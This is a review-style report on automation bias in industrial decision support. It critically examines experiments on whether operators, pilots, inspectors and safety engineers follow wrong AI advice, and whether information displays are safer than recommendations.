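Some researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant knowledge on tasks that were not part of their work.

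Three studies in which experts performed a realistic version of their own task found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also used experts in this way. (The groups add up to one more than the survey's total of nine, but the pattern is clear.) Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. People who are paid per task, for example, have a good reason to accept the AI's answer and go on to the next one.

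Skitka's participants were students earning course credit, and nothing would have happened to them if a simulated gauge stayed in the red. An operator whose own plant is at risk will probably check more often, so two-thirds is likely too high an estimate of how often operators follow wrong advice in routine work.

However, the objection does not show that experts are safe. The pilots who shut down an engine, the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, and most of the pathologists were experts doing something close to their normal jobs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), also concluded that both novices and experts are affected. Four studies that found no bias are strong evidence that there was none only if each was large enough to detect a modest effect.

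The effect of expertise is also hard to separate from how easy the advice is to check. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, most of the studies that found bias involved predictions, which people tend to find more difficult. An expert can examine an image of a suspected tumour, but can't see next year's outcome. Similarly, a plant engineer can go and see whether a valve is open, but even an experienced one can't yet check whether a bearing will last another six months.

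The more experienced pathologists did seem to rely less on the AI's advice. Rosbach and colleagues grouped them into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15, and each step up was associated with a fall of 0.06 in reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure includes reliance on correct advice, so some of the most experienced pathologists may have been rejecting correct advice they needed.

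The evidence on time pressure conflicts as well. In the pathology study, the experts gave half their estimates under a ten-second countdown. They changed a correct judgement to match wrong advice 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. But when they did so under the countdown, their estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. Their overall reliance on the AI also rose under the countdown, from 0.48 to 0.54. Nineteen cases in each condition are too few to settle whether time pressure matters, and results from earlier studies of other tasks conflict on whether it makes people rely on automation more or less.

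One possible explanation is that people under pressure skip whichever step takes longer. They may not read the advice when they can judge a case at a glance, and may accept it unchecked when checking means opening three other displays. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown. This is closer to the conditions under which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency, where other tasks compete for a person's attention. The gas controller with 60 alarms in ten minutes faces both kinds of pressure, and checking any one alarm delays the other 59.

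## Is information safer than a recommendation?

Information seems safer than a recommendation when the machine is wrong, but it is unclear by how much, and wrong information can still leave people worse off than having no machine. Restricting an AI system to information is attractive because people could still benefit from its analysis while deciding for themselves what to do. Researchers test this by giving each group an aid that is right equally often and varying only whether it describes the situation or recommends a response.

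### Pilots, ice and two kinds of display

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared the two kinds of help in a simulated air-defence task, in which participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. One group saw the aid's identification of the aircraft, a second saw a recommended response, and a third saw both. The aid helped all three groups when it was right, and its errors harmed performance least in the group that saw only the identification.

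Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, ran a similar comparison with 27 pilots and a more dangerous problem. Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. A pilot generally pushes the nose down for a wing stall and pulls it up for a tail stall. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do.

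Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who worked on the wider project to build such an icing system, describe the set-up. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tail ice and four had none. The aid was right 70% of the time.

Pilots stalled in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% when the aid was accurate and 89% when it was inaccurate. If the aid was right on 70% of the icy approaches, pilots who had it would have stalled on about 39% of them, compared with 30% for pilots without it. At these rates, the aid would have reduced stalls overall only if it was wrong less than about 17% of the time.

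The stall rates combine the two displays, so they show how dangerous wrong output was overall, but not how much the command display added to the danger. Sarter and Schroeder did find that wrong output hurt performance more with the command display, and more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be better in high-risk fields, such as process control, unless designers can assume perfect reliability.

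The status display was close to a recommendation, since a pilot who believed the ice was on the tail would know which recovery to use. The command display still did more harm. This may be because pilots who had to work out the recovery themselves thought about the symptoms a moment longer and had another chance to notice that the shaking did not fit.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) gave 18 participants a simulated military targeting task. One version of the aid organised information, and three others gave different degrees of help with the decision, the strongest of which was to name a single best choice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that every version improved performance when its output was right. When the output was wrong, decisions were less accurate than without an aid, and accuracy fell most when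 the aid named a single best choice.

Rovira and colleagues also varied the aid's reliability. At 80% reliability, wrong output reduced performance more in the three decision versions than in the information version. At 60%, it reduced performance with both kinds. The advantage of information may therefore depend on how reliable the aid is, so a designer could not assume that the gap found in one system would be the same size in another.

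### The same wrong diagnosis with three aids

Manzey and colleagues used a setting more like a plant's control room, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits until something broke. Participants then had to find the cause, such as a leaking valve or faulty sensor, and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair took a minute, during which they controlled the affected part by hand. They also had two small side tasks.

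The researchers trained 56 engineering students for most of a day and then divided them into four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second received a diagnosis of each fault, and the third received the diagnosis plus a list of actions. In the fourth group, the aid also carried out the actions once the participant approved them, so it was not advisory in the regulators' sense.

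The researchers warned everyone with an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis. Participants checked by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, each of which opened for ten seconds. The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly during the experiment and then got one wrong.

| | No aid | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, actions and execution on approval |
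|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses while the aid was reliable | About 91% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Average time to identify a fault | Longer than with an aid | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was outside its limits | Longer than with an aid | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Wrong diagnosis of the final fault | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

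Removing the recommended actions would have barely reduced performance when the aid was right, since the second and third groups performed about equally well, but it would also have prevented almost no errors when the aid was wrong. The task helps to explain why those errors would have remained. The planted error was in the diagnosis, which all three aids provided, and each cause had its own repair on the menu, so participants who believed the diagnosis did not need a recommendation to choose the wrong repair.

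The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the opposite case, in which a machine identifies the fault correctly but recommends the wrong response. For example, an AI system might correctly report a worn pump bearing but wrongly suggest running the pump until the next planned outage. Information support would remove the wrong recommendation.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that commission errors occurred regardless of the degree of automation. The evidence for this is weak because each group had only 14 people and each person received only one wrong diagnosis. An experiment of this size would usually miss a true difference of 20 percentage points. In earlier experiments with related versions of the task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so a difference of one person between two groups means very little.

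### Manual performance after the aid was gone

In the last part of the experiment, all participants worked without an aid. Those who had received a diagnosis, with or without recommended actions, kept the oxygen within its limits better than at the start, presumably because of practice. Those whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. No group became worse at diagnosing faults, even though an aid had diagnosed them for two hours.

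This is some evidence for keeping AI away from the controls, since the people who kept operating the system by hand retained that skill. It gives no reason to prefer information to a recommendation, because the group given information and the group given a recommendation both improved. The effect was weak, and Manzey and colleagues point out that an experiment lasting a few hours may underestimate a loss that builds up over months or years.

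An earlier experiment on a similar task, by Lorenz and colleagues in 2002, had the opposite result. Users of the most automated aid, which acted by itself unless they vetoed it, spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better when it stopped working. But this aid waited a fixed time before acting, whereas users of the less automated aid could save time by accepting its diagnosis quickly. The wait may explain the difference, so the result is weak evidence that more automation makes people more careful.

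### People who looked at the evidence and missed it

Information support requires people to consult the evidence and choose for themselves, but that may not ensure they catch errors. Most of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had consulted the evidence, and eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was mistaken. The participants who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it moved on at their usual speed.

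To find out what these people had taken in, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, using only the most automated aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as each participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the participant had just seen.

Eleven of the 88 followed the aid. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of the five could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the display had shown a much lower one. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why.

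Participants were much less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the aid fail. Nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail followed the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a failure at the beginning of the session. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times just before the wrong diagnosis had no clear effect.

The second experiment suggests why the choice between information and recommendations might matter less than expected, although it did not compare the two. If people look at the data without taking it in, an aid that only gives a diagnosis can mislead them too. Those four participants would also have appeared to check thoroughly in a log of which screens they opened.

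### Where the danger is supposed to begin

A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, by Manzey, Onnasch and other researchers, found that a higher degree of automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but made performance worse when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise this pattern in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

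Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the aids in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how closely the two orders matched. A score of +1 means that performance always rose with automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no pattern. The average score was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the machine stopped working and people had to take over.

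Six of the experiments included both aids that analyse information and aids that select an action. The averages for these six were more extreme, at +0.68 and −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that a failure is most likely to cause harm when designers move from the first kind of aid to the second, and advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever manual takeover is important.

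The second of those averages is weaker support for restricting AI to information than it appears, because only two of the six experiments contributed to it, and both came from Manzey's research group. In one of them, the life-support experiment, manual performance suffered only with the aid that also carried out the actions. The loss there began at the step from recommending an action to performing it, which comes after the step from information to recommendation.

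The measure also concerns a different kind of failure, in which people take over after a machine breaks down completely. The main worry about advisory AI is that it keeps working and gives a wrong answer. Onnasch and colleagues counted mistakes caused by wrong advice separately, under situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment contributed only to the figure for routine performance, even though its most important finding was about wrong output. The individual experiments are therefore better evidence than the average on the effects of wrong output.

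### Licensed operators in a reactor simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and many of the tasks were simple. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the operation of a whole plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system.

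The predicted harm did not appear. The crews' situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, while their workload and their performance during failures did not clearly change. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers of complex workplaces should be cautious about relying on the lumberjack model.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the procedure system worked correctly throughout. The fault was in the simulated plant, where a valve in the pressure relief system would not close, and a more capable aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to remove the aid, or make it suggest a wrong step or leave out a critical fact.

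They also disputed the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered most in a given situation. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. At Three Mile Island, the operators did not know that a valve was open.

The experiment did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews it may have been too small to detect a difference during failures. The operators' own ratings also did not match its result, as they reported more difficulty with being "out of the loop" as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight because the ratings addressed the question most directly.

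Jamieson and Skraaning had anticipated some of this criticism. In a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they defended the awareness measure, arguing that it had responded to changes in the scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. They added that other experiments in the same laboratory had used similar methods and found the expected effects. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they answered Wickens and colleagues point by point and kept their conclusion.

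The objection about what failed is hard to answer if the aim is to learn about wrong advice, because none of the crews received any. The experiment is also a poor test of information against recommendations because a procedure tells operators what to do, whether it is on paper or on a screen, though neither side stressed this. Automating the procedure changes how operators follow the instructions, but even the least automated version contains them.

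Jamieson and Skraaning have a stronger case for doubting that results from students apply to crews. In their 2018 presentation, they compare six experiments in complex workplaces and find little of the predicted harm. But one of the six is the icing experiment, for which they list only routine performance, as the meta-analysis did. The commercial pilots in that experiment, who flew a realistic simulator, performed worse when the output was wrong, and worst when the wrong output was a command. Including that result would have made the case against the model look weaker.

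Work can be hard to classify by its degree of automation. For a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer rated the degree of automation in six control-room scenarios. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the ratings from records of what the automatic systems and operators had done, different reasonable formulas gave different answers, and almost any classification was possible. Classifying a single output as information or a recommendation is usually easier than rating a whole scenario.

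Two other studies used realistic tasks, but they do not settle the matter because neither compared information with a recommended action when the same errors were planted in both. Tao (2021) studied automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found better performance and lower workload at a high level of automation, but poorer situation awareness, which contradicts the result from the licensed crews. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe tested expert participants in a complex control simulation with three levels of automation and found support for some of the laboratory results.

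### Evidence without a verdict

The "information" in most of these experiments was already a conclusion. The icing display located the ice, and the life-support aid named the fault. An AI system could instead present only the relevant evidence and leave both the diagnosis and the choice of action to the user.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea. Their system set out the evidence for and against each answer a person might consider, without recommending one. They compared it with a system that recommended an answer and one that gave an explanation but no recommendation. People who received evidence on both sides made more accurate decisions and relied on the AI less than people with either alternative. They also rejected the AI when it was right slightly more often than people who received a recommendation.

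The task was not industrial, so the size of the benefit may not carry over, but the format resembles the support/refute tables that EPRI's TroubleBot produces. The result suggests that such a table could protect users better than a diagnosis with a confidence figure. Even without a verdict, however, the table would still lack any records that the AI failed to find.

### The price of leaving out the recommendation

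A plant that switches from recommendations to information gives up some help whenever the machine is right. Suppose a recommendation produces *g* more correct decisions per case than information does when the machine is right, and *c* fewer when it is wrong. If the machine is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the recommendation leads to more correct decisions overall when:

*e* < *g* / (*g* + *c*)

For example, suppose operators choose the right valve setting 95% of the time with correct information and 97% of the time with a correct recommendation. When the machine is wrong, they choose correctly 60% of the time with information and 40% with a recommendation. Then *g* is 0.02, *c* is 0.20, and the recommendation is better if the machine is wrong in fewer than about 9% of cases. If a mistake caused by wrong advice does five times as much harm as one prevented by good advice, the limit falls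 to about 2%.

These numbers are invented, and the experiments do not supply real ones for an industrial plant. In the life-support task, both *g* and *c* were close to zero, so it hardly mattered whether the system informed or recommended. In the icing task, *c* was clearly above zero. The calculation does show that a very accurate system that only informs could lead to more bad decisions than one that recommends, particularly if its users struggle to work out the right response.

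Time pressure can also favour a recommendation. Bragg and colleagues thought that a command display might be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if it sometimes risks a wrong action. They preferred the status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would be very severe. A gas controller facing a sudden loss of pressure is in a similar position to the pilot in a stall. An engineer deciding whether a pump can run until the next outage has more time, and can form a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. None of the aids in these experiments required users to do that.

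## What has been measured with industrial operators, inspectors and safety engineers?

Experiments set in industrial work have mostly measured how quickly people act on AI advice and how demanding they find the task. Many of the participants were students. Few of the experiments included wrong advice, so the results are better evidence about the benefits of advisory AI than about over-reliance.

### A simulated formaldehyde plant

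Researchers in Turin, Dublin and Aalborg built a simulated control room for a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), 92 volunteers used it with different kinds of help. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were doctoral candidates or professors. They had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures.

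The volunteers formed four groups. The first had paper procedures and alarms that all looked alike. The second had the same procedures but alarms coloured by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same equipment as the third plus AI advice, so comparing these two groups isolates the effect of the AI.

Every volunteer dealt with three faults:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, so the operator had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.
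- The tank's main nitrogen supply failed. The operator had to switch to a slow-starting backup and reduce the pump's power to slow the fall in pressure.
- A temperature control failed in the heat recovery section. The operator could not fix it from the control room, and had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague worked on it outside.

To make its recommendations, the AI in Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues' *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) first looked for readings that did not fit together. For example, automatic control normally keeps the nitrogen flow at about 4 cubic metres an hour, so a much lower flow in automatic mode was unlikely unless something had broken. If a particular fault would explain the combination, the AI reported that fault.

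The program then predicted the plant's condition for each of the next ten minutes and compared the possible actions by their expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*a*, *h*) × P(*h* | readings)

Here *a* is an action, *h* is a possible outcome such as an explosion in the tank, U is the value of that outcome, and P is its probability given the readings. The program recommended the action with the highest total. For some settings it gave only a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, which had learned by trial and error, then picked an exact figure, such as 5.6. If that figure fell outside the range, the operator saw only the range.

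This safeguard catches disagreements between the two models. It would probably miss a wrong diagnosis, because the diagnosis determines both the range and which second model the program uses.

The AI group acted sooner on all three faults. In the table, reaction time is how long participants took to make the first control action, usually switching a control from automatic to manual. Response time is how long they took to make the required adjustment. The averages come from 21 people in each group.

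| Fault | Reaction time without AI | Reaction time with AI | Response time without AI | Response time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | 339 seconds | 259 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | 361 seconds | 155 seconds |
| Temperature control | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | 788 seconds | 680 seconds |

The difference in reaction time was statistically significant for the first two faults, but the difference in response time was significant only for the nitrogen supply fault. Part of the time advantage may have arisen because the AI could report a fault before any alarm sounded.

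Acting sooner did not clearly make the plant safer. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared consequences such as air entering the tank, the reactor overheating and the plant shutting down, and found them nearly the same in both groups. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report better "overall performance" with AI for the first two faults, but that measure ranks people by how soon they cleared the alarm. The minutes gained could still matter in a faster-developing fault.

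### Lower workload, and perhaps lower awareness

Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured workload mainly with a standard questionnaire of six ratings. Only frustration was clearly lower with AI. The overall score, mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly between the groups, so the questionnaire gives little support to their conclusion that the AI reduced workload.

The same team later looked for physical signs of effort in 41 participants (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*). The AI group had significantly smaller pupils during critical alarms, which can indicate less mental effort. Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Pupils also respond to light, and the AI group spent more time looking at the suggestion box, so screen brightness may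 explain some of the difference.

After each fault, the groups rated their own awareness of the situation about equally. But when researchers asked questions during the task and graded the answers from 1 to 5, the AI group scored significantly lower. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied too much on the AI, while people who worked through the ordinary procedures took longer but understood the plant better.

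That is plausible, but the groups answered different questions, which Amazu and colleagues list. People without AI were asked which alarm needed checking first and why an alarm had gone off, while people with AI were asked what the AI's suggestion was about and whether it was clear. Only the last question, about what would change in the plant after the participant's action, was worded the same for everyone. The AI group also seems to have scored lower on that question, which is the experiment's best evidence for a real loss of awareness.

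*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that the AI group answered straight after particular actions, while the others answered at around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes.

Abbas and colleagues found that, within the AI group, people who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions had higher awareness scores. Two of the three awareness questions were about the suggestions, so simply reading them would have raised a person's score. The finding therefore may not be evidence against the idea that following the AI reduces awareness. The paper's abstract reports that awareness increased, although its results section reports that it was lower with AI.

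### Why correct advice cannot reveal over-reliance

The experiment did not test wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as "ideally optimal" and used the distance between a participant's setting and the AI's as a measure of performance. A participant who copied the AI's setting without thinking would get a perfect score on that measure.

A trial in which the AI is never wrong cannot measure how well operators reject wrong suggestions, however many people take part. Suppose two operators both accept every correct suggestion, but one checks the gauges first and would reject 80% of wrong suggestions, while the other checks nothing and would reject none. In such a trial, both make the same decisions, and the careful operator looks worse because checking takes time. If the AI were wrong on 50 faults out of 1,000, the careful operator would follow 10 wrong suggestions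 and the other would follow all 50.

The AI's first diagnosis was not always right, even in this experiment. When the nitrogen supply failed, the program initially diagnosed a fault in the control valve, then changed its diagnosis when a check ten seconds later showed that the problem remained. Because the program corrected itself, nobody had to catch the mistake.

One more scenario could have filled the gap. If a faulty sensor had reported a low nitrogen flow while the true flow was normal, the AI would probably have recommended adding nitrogen, even though the tank's pressure reading would have shown that this was unnecessary. The researchers could then have compared how many participants added nitrogen with the AI's advice and how many did so after seeing the same faulty reading without AI.

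The results are also limited because the participants were students. Mietkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that professional plant operators may respond differently. Experienced operators might benefit less from the AI because they need it less, and they might also notice its errors sooner.

### Inspectors and imperfect aids

Research on inspection has come closer to measuring over-reliance. Non-destructive testing means looking for cracks and other flaws without damaging the component, for example by sending ultrasound through a weld. In mechanised testing, a machine moves the probe and records the data, and a person evaluates it afterwards. Bertović (2016) studied the risks of this work in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, with the nuclear industry as a main example.

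She first analysed how a mechanised inspection could fail and found weak points in the recording and the evaluation. Possible remedies included a second inspector and an automated aid for evaluating the data. She then tested experimentally whether each remedy created new problems.

Participants found defects and estimated their size using an aid, which made some mistakes. They accepted some of its errors, which Bertović links partly to checking its results too little. They also rejected some of its correct results, perhaps because they had misunderstood the task. Together, these two kinds of misjudgment made the size estimates less reliable. Telling participants that the aid was highly reliable did not change how they judged its performance.

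The dissertation's abstract gives no error rates and does not say whether the participants were working inspectors. It is evidence that both kinds of mistake can occur when people evaluate inspection data, but a plant could not use it to estimate how often they occur.

Rejecting even a small share of an accurate aid's correct results can outweigh the benefit of catching its errors, because the aid produces far more correct results than errors. Suppose an aid sizes 90 out of 100 flaws correctly, and an inspector corrects 4 of its 10 errors but replaces 5 of its 90 correct sizes with wrong ones. Together they size 89 flaws correctly, one fewer than the aid alone.

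Inspectors who knew that a colleague would repeat their work tried just as hard as people working alone, although Bertović had thought they might make less effort. The second inspector did better after hearing that the first was more experienced, whereas she had expected them to relax. She suggests that people may compensate for a partner as well as lean on one, though she also points to limitations in the method.

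EPRI's ultrasonic system steers examiners towards particular regions. To test AI like this, researchers would need to place real flaws in regions the AI had passed as clean and count how many the examiners still found.

### Diagnosing faults in nuclear plants

Decision support for nuclear operators predates current AI. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students, with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. A support system that used fixed rules to match symptoms to procedures cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. The researchers did not measure the students' awareness of the situation.

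Newer designs give operators more information for checking the AI's advice. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) presents a display for an AI that diagnoses abnormal events. The display shows the most likely diagnosis, the plant systems that contributed to it, and the time left before the reactor would trip. It also has a table showing whether each condition required to enter the matching procedure is true or false.

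The table of conditions is probably the most useful part for catching a wrong diagnosis. The conditions come from the plant's procedures rather than from the AI, so an operator can check the AI's diagnosis against them. The check is only partly independent, because a broken sensor could make both the diagnosis and the table wrong.

Other features may discourage checking. Cho and Lee want operators to compare several possible diagnoses, but the screen shows only the top one until the operator selects it, and a busy operator might never open the list. The display also shows the results of its sensor checks only when it finds a fault, so the absence of a result is ambiguous, as it is with the leak detector.

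Cho and Lee have left tests with operators to future work, so it is unknown whether operators would use the display as intended. Good test cases would be the three conditions in which they say AI diagnosis may fail: events unlike those in its training data, faulty instruments, and differences between a simulator and the real plant. Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study used licensed crews, but it could not show how they respond to wrong advice because their procedure system never gave any.

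### Power grids, railways and a press line

In *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025) searched four databases for papers on AI support in control rooms and analysed 25 recent ones in depth. Four were about electric power, four about nuclear plants and two about railways. Eighteen included some kind of assessment, but only 11 had a user-centred one.

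The evidence is also less varied than readers might assume from the number of papers, since at least three of them come from the formaldehyde project. Mancuso and colleagues found that researchers often mention trust but seldom measure it rigorously, usually relying on questionnaires and interviews. In one of the two railway papers, for example, researchers interviewed people about how fair, reliable and transparent they found the system.

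Such answers are a poor guide to what people do. The students in Skitka's flying task underrated their aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong directions. A grid operator could likewise report moderate trust in an AI system but accept all its recommendations, particularly during a busy shift.

In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) asked three experienced press-line operators in car manufacturing to respond to four machine problems, using data from a real hydraulic press. The operators first used a display that gave only warnings and error codes, then one that also gave causes, signs of the AI's confidence and recommended actions. Apak reports steadier trust and better awareness with the fuller display.

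With three people, the result could easily reflect individual habits, and Apak presents it as exploratory. The operators saw the same problems on both displays, so they may have remembered some answers. Because the fuller display added both recommendations and explanations, the study cannot separate their effects. Apak does not report any deliberate errors in the advice.

### *The Competence Shadow* and hazard analysis

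Safety engineers decide which hazards a plant or machine must be protected against, so a hazard they miss can go unaddressed for years. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that AI help can narrow the range of hazards they consider. An engineer who starts from a plausible AI-written list may check the items on it and never think of hazards it left out.

Siddique turns this into a formula. Let *q*<sub>AI</sub> be the share of all hazards that the AI finds and *q*<sub>h</sub> the share that an engineer would find working alone. If the AI goes first and one engineer reviews its list, the share they find together is:

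*Q* = *q*<sub>AI</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>AI</sub>) × *s* × *q*<sub>h</sub>

The factor *s* is how much of their normal ability the engineer keeps when looking for hazards the AI missed. Siddique calculates it by multiplying four numbers:

- 0.8, because the AI's list makes some kinds of hazard harder to think of
- 0.3, because checking the list takes up 70% of the engineer's effort
- 0.7, because engineers drop some of their own findings when the AI does not share them
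- 0.6, because managers shorten the schedule once they see how fast the AI works

The product is about 0.10. If the AI finds 65% of hazards and the engineer alone would find 85%, the two together find only 68%. Siddique compares this with other ways of organising the work:

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI first, then one reviewer | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
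| Engineers do the analysis and the AI helps with paperwork | 84% |
| One engineer first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique describes these percentages as illustrative, says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and calls for controlled studies. The evidence behind them is mostly about automation bias in other kinds of work.

The conclusion depends heavily on *s*. With the same abilities for the AI and the engineer, letting the AI go first does no harm if *s* is at least 0.67. An experiment that measured *s* would therefore be more useful than refining the formula further.

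The largest loss in the example comes from Siddique's assumption that an engineer with 30% of their effort left for searching finds 30% as many of the remaining hazards. People often find the obvious problems first, so 30% of the effort might produce well over 30% of the findings. But the hazards an AI misses may be the ones that take longest to find.

The comparison between arrangements is also uneven, because the version with separate work has three engineers and the version in which the AI goes first has one. Nearly all of the gain from separate work comes from the extra engineers. With a single engineer, Siddique's formula for separate work gives about 84%, slightly less than the engineer would find alone. With three engineers, removing the AI lowers the result by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

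The shortened schedule also affects the comparison, because Siddique expects some time pressure when the engineer goes first but leaves it out of that formula. If time pressure reduced the engineer's ability by 15%, the result would fall from 90% to 81%. The ranking of the arrangements may still be right, since an engineer who has not seen the AI's list cannot be anchored by it, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

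The published example also contains a mistake. Siddique states that letting the AI go first does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%. The correction strengthens Siddique's argument, because the AI must be almost as good as the engineer.

The model gives every hazard equal weight and assumes that reviewers keep every real hazard on the AI's list. A team that found 90% of hazards but missed a runaway reaction could be worse off than one that found 80%, including that reaction. A reviewer who deleted correct entries would lower the result further, as happened with the correct sizes in Bertović's experiment.

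Studies of AI-written hazard analyses cannot provide the missing values. Siddique cites one in which 64% of a language model's responses contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Newer models may do better. These figures measure the quality of what the AI wrote, but the formula requires the share of all real hazards that the AI found. They also don't measure how the engineers' own search for hazards changed after they read the AI's answer.

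### The missing measurements

| Study | Who took part | Was the advice ever wrong? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formaldehyde plant (Mietkiewicz and colleagues; Abbas and colleagues) | Mostly chemical engineering students | No planted errors | Faster reactions to two of three faults; similar plant outcomes |
| Evaluation of inspection data (Bertović) | Occupations not given in the abstract | Yes | People accepted some errors and rejected some correct results |
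| Choice of nuclear procedure (Hsieh and colleagues) | 32 graduate students | No planted errors described by Abbas and colleagues | Fewer errors and faster decisions |
| Nuclear diagnosis display (Cho and Lee) | Nobody yet | Not tested | A design |
| Press-line maintenance (Apak) | Three experienced operators | No planted errors described | Steadier trust with a fuller display; no statistical test |
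| Hazard analysis (Siddique) | Nobody | The model assumes that the AI misses 35% of hazards | Calculated from assumed values |

None of these studies measured how often practising operators or safety engineers follow wrong AI advice when other evidence could show them the error. None tested a language model with plant staff, or compared giving people information with giving them a recommendation when both contained the same error. Participants worked with the AI for hours at most.

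Measuring the first of these would take more professionals than most researchers can recruit. A wrong diagnosis surprises an operator only once or twice, so each operator provides few useful cases. If 5 out of 20 operators followed a wrong diagnosis, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Even if 60 operators faced one and nobody followed it, the true rate could still be about 5%. Plants could collect more cases by adding wrong AI advice to their crews' existing simulator training, and could run the same faults without AI for comparison.

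## How much protection does a human check add?

A human check can catch most of an AI system's errors or almost none, depending on how often the person misses the same faults as the AI. Suppose an AI system misses 5% of faults and an engineer working alone misses 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined miss rate of 0.05%, or one fault in 2,000. That figure is correct only if the engineer finds the faults the AI missed as easily as any others. Risk analysts faced this problem long before AI, because operators have always worked with instruments and colleagues that can mislead them. When analysts estimate how much protection a human check adds, their figure is usually much lower than the one from multiplying the rates.

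### The usual limit on credit for an operator

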